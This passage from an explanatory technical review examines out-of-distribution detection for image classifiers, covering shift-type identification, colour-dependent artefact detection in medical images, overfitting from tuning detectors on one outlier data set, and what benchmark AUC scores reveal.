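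Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. When the model received sentence pairs from image captions instead of its usual sources, the detectors missed at least 95% of them at the same 5% false positive rate, so they did no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random. These misses may be harmless, since the task was the same and the model might still have answered correctly.

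Some popular improvements add an assumption about Q. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It identified bottles and cans as foreign because they resemble cups, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to avoid giving any class a high probability on a set of outliers, improved detection of most new classes but not of MNIST digits. It also cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

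Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's parameters, and researchers often take high uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. But this uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, whether or not shifted inputs exist. In a test with three classes, more training data made such a detector worse. More data from P should make detection easier, so the method must be measuring something other than unfamiliarity.

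### Does a score reveal the kind of shift?

An engineer may want to know whether an image is blurred, which calls for a cleaner image, or shows a new kind of object, which calls for retraining. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues to this question. Under the same condition, there are two shifted distributions that differ from P and from each other but give a score exactly the same distribution as P does. An engineer using only that score cannot detect either shift or tell the two apart.

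Ordinary shifts cause a milder form of the problem. Jaziri and colleagues tested detectors trained on CIFAR-10 against five kinds of shifted image: adversarially altered photographs, mirrored ones, partly blacked-out ones, butterflies and handwritten digits. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUC of 0.84. A small network trained to identify the kind of shift from that distance was right only 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. With ImageNet as P, the AUC was 0.64 and the accuracy was 19%.

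Combining scores recovers some of the lost information. On CIFAR-10, a network that received all the standard scores was right 71% of the time. The paper's method, DISC, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and measures the differences in several ways. It also reached 71% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it reached 62%, compared with 34% for the combined standard scores. These accuracies require labeled examples of every kind of shift, so they don't show that DISC would recognise a new one.

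### Artefacts the colour of the target

Researchers often assume that shifted inputs are easier to detect the less they resemble the training data. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the opposite can happen. They named the effect after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

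In one experiment, classifiers were trained on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks or colour charts, and 40 detectors were then tested on photographs that contained them. Most detectors did better when the ink or chart was similar in colour to the reddish-brown lesions. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. On average, the AUC was lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones by 7.1 points for detectors that use hidden-layer features and by 1.5 points for those that use the classifier's final layers.

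Detectors that did better on similar colours tended to have slightly larger drops, so the smaller drop is not a good reason to prefer detectors of the second kind. The figures also somewhat overstate every detector's performance, because the comparison used each one's best settings.

Two further experiments suggest that the colours themselves caused the difference. The team digitally recoloured the charts, changing nothing else in the photographs, and the effect remained for most detectors. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added small squares of varying brightness. The AUC was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, the pattern reversed, and the AUC was 4.3% lower for the brightest squares.

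The Mahalanobis formula may explain this. It divides differences by the variance of the training features, so even a large difference adds little to the distance in directions where those features vary a lot. Changes in ink colour tended to lie in such directions. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap. The team chose these directions using colour charts and tested the correction on ink, so it carried over to a different artefact, though one that varied in the same way.

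The missed artefacts did matter. Purple ink lowered the lesion classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

### Tuning on one outlier data set

Researchers tune many detectors' settings on examples of shifted images, then usually check the result on other images from the same data set. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out that this check can't distinguish a detector that recognises unfamiliar images from one that recognises that data set.

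They therefore fitted detectors in two ways and tested both on the same half of a shifted data set. One fit used the other half of that data set, and the other used only different shifted data sets. They repeated this with 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six designs trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the average AUC in percent.

| What was fitted | ImageNet, same data set | ImageNet, other data sets | CIFAR-100, same data set | CIFAR-100, other data sets |
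|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Linear score on 13 summary measures | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Linear score on all features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On ImageNet, fitting a linear score to all the features appears to gain 9.8 points over fitting nothing, but the gain is only 2.5 points on a new data set. On CIFAR-100, the apparent gain is 13.7 points, but on a new data set the fitted score does 6.1 points worse than fitting nothing.

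The loss depended more on whether the detector had information about which known class an image resembled than on its number of parameters. If most texture photographs happen to resemble doormats, a detector fitted to textures can succeed by flagging anything near the doormat class, which doesn't help it detect foreign animals. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the loss, because increasing the number of parameters from 13 to 540,000 with the same 13 inputs raised the gap between the two tests by only 1.6 points.

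Lee and Kang tested this by computing a linear score from an image's distances to all the class averages. With the distances in a fixed order, the score could depend on particular classes, and the gap between the two tests was 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100. Sorting the distances from smallest to largest removed the link between each distance and its class, and the gap fell to 3.1 points on ImageNet and 6.8 on CIFAR-100.

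For a linear score, they derive the gap from the geometry of the features. Let Δ be the displacement of the new data set's average from that of the training data, measured in standard deviations, and let θ be its angle to the average displacement of the data sets used for fitting. The separation lost by not having fitted the new data set is

‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ).

The detector keeps all of its separation if the new data set lies in the same direction as the old ones, and loses all of it if the new data set lies at right angles to them. Over 274 comparisons, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured gaps. The formula assumes that the training and shifted features have the same covariance. One can compute it without running the second test, but it requires examples from the new data set, so it can't predict the loss for an unknown Q.

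Tuning a single constant on a separate validation data set caused no such gap, but it changed the average AUC little, raising it by 0.3 points on ImageNet and lowering it by 0.1 on CIFAR-100. Fitting on more shifted data sets also narrowed the gap, which was still shrinking at the largest number available.

### What does a high benchmark AUC show?

A high AUC does establish something about the two distributions in the benchmark. The earlier bound on the AUC rearranges to

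TV(P, Q) ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

An AUC of 0.99 therefore means that the total variation distance between P and Q is at least 0.86, apart from sampling error. A low AUC does not show that P and Q are close. Glow's AUC on house numbers is 0.069, but other detectors exceed 0.99 on the same images.

Even within one data set, detectors with similarly high AUCs can differ greatly in their worst cases. At least seven of the detectors that Yoon and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on house numbers. The team then trained a generator to produce new house numbers and searched for those that each detector was most likely to accept. The AUC of outlier exposure fell from 0.997 to 0.62, while that of another detector, CSI, fell from 0.998 to 0.89. These worst-case scores don't estimate performance on ordinary house numbers, but they reveal a large difference between the two detectors that the original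 benchmark didn't show.

No single detector performs best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores for networks trained on four image collections. For convolutional networks, scores based on the logits performed best when the shifted images resembled the training images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. For fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how well a few principal components reconstruct the features.

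They also tried to choose detectors without any shifted images, using only eight measurements of how tightly a network's features cluster by class. They learned the selection rule on one convolutional design and applied it to another. The resulting shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best detector by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single score. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length. So the right choice of detector depends partly on the network, which an engineer can measure, and partly on Q.

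For an unknown Q, a benchmark is informative only if its data sets resemble the shifts to come. Suppose, optimistically, that five benchmark data sets and the next real shift are independent draws from the same population of shifts. The chance that the next shift has the lowest AUC of the six is then one in six, and reducing it to 5% would take 19 benchmark data sets. Even then, the calculation doesn't limit how low the AUC might be. Researchers also don't draw their data sets at random. They choose available collections that look clearly different to people, while a hospital's next shift may come from a new scanner or a black ink mark.
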